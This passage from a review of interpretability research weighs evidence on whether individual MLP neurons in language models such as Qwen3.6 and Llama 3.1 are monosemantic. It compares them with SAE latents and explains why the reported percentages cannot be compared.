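Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides some of the missing tests. It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a judge model used to tell text that activated a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything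 in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

Random text is an easy alternative, as it was in the tests of latents. The second result is more impressive, but it shows only that a description includes at least some of what the neuron responds to.

Tigges and colleagues also grouped each neuron's firings by which other neurons caused them and which used the result. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. This partly answers Nanda's objection, because the groups depend on how the model uses the neuron and not only on whether a reader sees a common theme. But they concede that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

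Their descriptions work best for strong activations, roughly the top 3% and bottom 3% of a neuron's range. To justify this focus, they kept only the 320 strongest of the 4,096 neurons (7.8%) in the chosen experts on each token and set the others to zero. The model's loss rose by only 2.9%.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, points out that this left out the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Counting its neurons too, the model kept about 18% of those active. The same post reports how many neurons 23 open models need if their loss may rise by 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share but a larger number:

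| Model family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M and 27B | 14,000 and 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B and 14B | 31,000 and 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B and 7B | 45,000 and 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B and 8B | 121,000 and 170,000 |

For the largest Gemma 3 model, that is about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers, whereas an SAE usually has tens or hundreds of active latents. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because researchers usually replace the hidden states at one place in the model with an SAE's reconstructions, while this test removed neurons throughout the model. But 286,000 neurons is far more than the 200 that were enough for subject-verb agreement, so a model can use few neurons for one narrow task and many to predict ordinary text.

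The router may also make expert neurons look more selective than they are, because it sends each expert only certain tokens, which gives a neuron there fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with an ordinary clustering algorithm instead, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The post does not report this check for the model Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) adds that the results depend on the texts Goodfire used, and wants tests on nonsense, on malicious prompts and on patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself.

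### Judging neurons by their output

Nearly all these tests look at what makes a neuron fire. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) looks at what a neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B takes part in recalling both John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and John, the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the token "John", though someone who judged it only by the texts that make it fire would call it polysemantic. Its automatic description covers only when it fires and doesn't mention the name.

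In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector, so its output can vary much less than the texts that activate it. The result shows that a neuron's effect is usually coherent, not that 99% of neurons respond to only one thing.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), the same researchers used individual neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods. An SAE trained for either purpose should therefore have to beat the neurons too, since they come with the model.

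Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, interpreting the residual stream would still require some kind of dictionary. In Llama 3.1 8B, roughly 459,000 neurons write into a space of 4,096 dimensions, so their output vectors have to overlap heavily. Evidence that neurons are interpretable therefore doesn't show that the residual stream's coordinates are interpretable, or that superposition is absent there. The neurons' output vectors could serve as a dictionary, and Shone and Dunlap found that these vectors keep roughly the same meaning across most layers. But a dictionary of MLP neurons leaves out what attention adds to the residual stream.

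### Why the percentages are not comparable

The table shows why the new figures cannot be read as a rise from 1.7% to 90% or compared with the scores of SAE latents.

| Study | What the researchers judged | Criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023 | Neurons in GPT-2 XL | A description predicts the neuron's activations | 1.7% pass |
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | Intervals of activation in a one-layer model | A 14-point rubric | Median of 0 for neurons, 12 for latents |
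| Cammarata, 2026 | 500 neurons in GPT-2 XL | One main meaning | About 70% |
| Cammarata, 2026 | Neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | One main job, with related offshoots allowed | About 90% |
| Tigges and colleagues | Descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | A judge separates activating text from random text | 95% accuracy |

As thezvi notes, the jump from 1.7% in 2023 to 90% in 2026 was not a like-for-like comparison. Both results concern the neurons of GPT-2 XL, but the tools and the criterion changed, and the figures don't show how much each contributed. Better tools probably account for some of the rise, since the language models that wrote and tested descriptions in 2023 were much weaker. The new criterion could also matter, because a neuron can have one main meaning even if a short description predicts its activations badly, for instance because it also fires weakly on many other tokens.

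The new percentages also don't show that neurons have caught up with latents, because they were reported without scores for latents under the same rules. Modern agents and a looser criterion would presumably raise latents' scores too. Of the recent studies, Shabalin and Piotrowski's comes closest to a matched test. It supports the second premise across the whole range of activations, but not for the strong ones that Goodfire concentrates on.

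To settle the matter, researchers would have to take neurons and latents from the same MLP of a recent model, have the same agents describe both, and test the descriptions on text that includes near misses and weak activations. They would have to count both poles of each neuron together and repeat the test on a randomised copy of the model, where any lead that comes only from recognising tokens would also appear.
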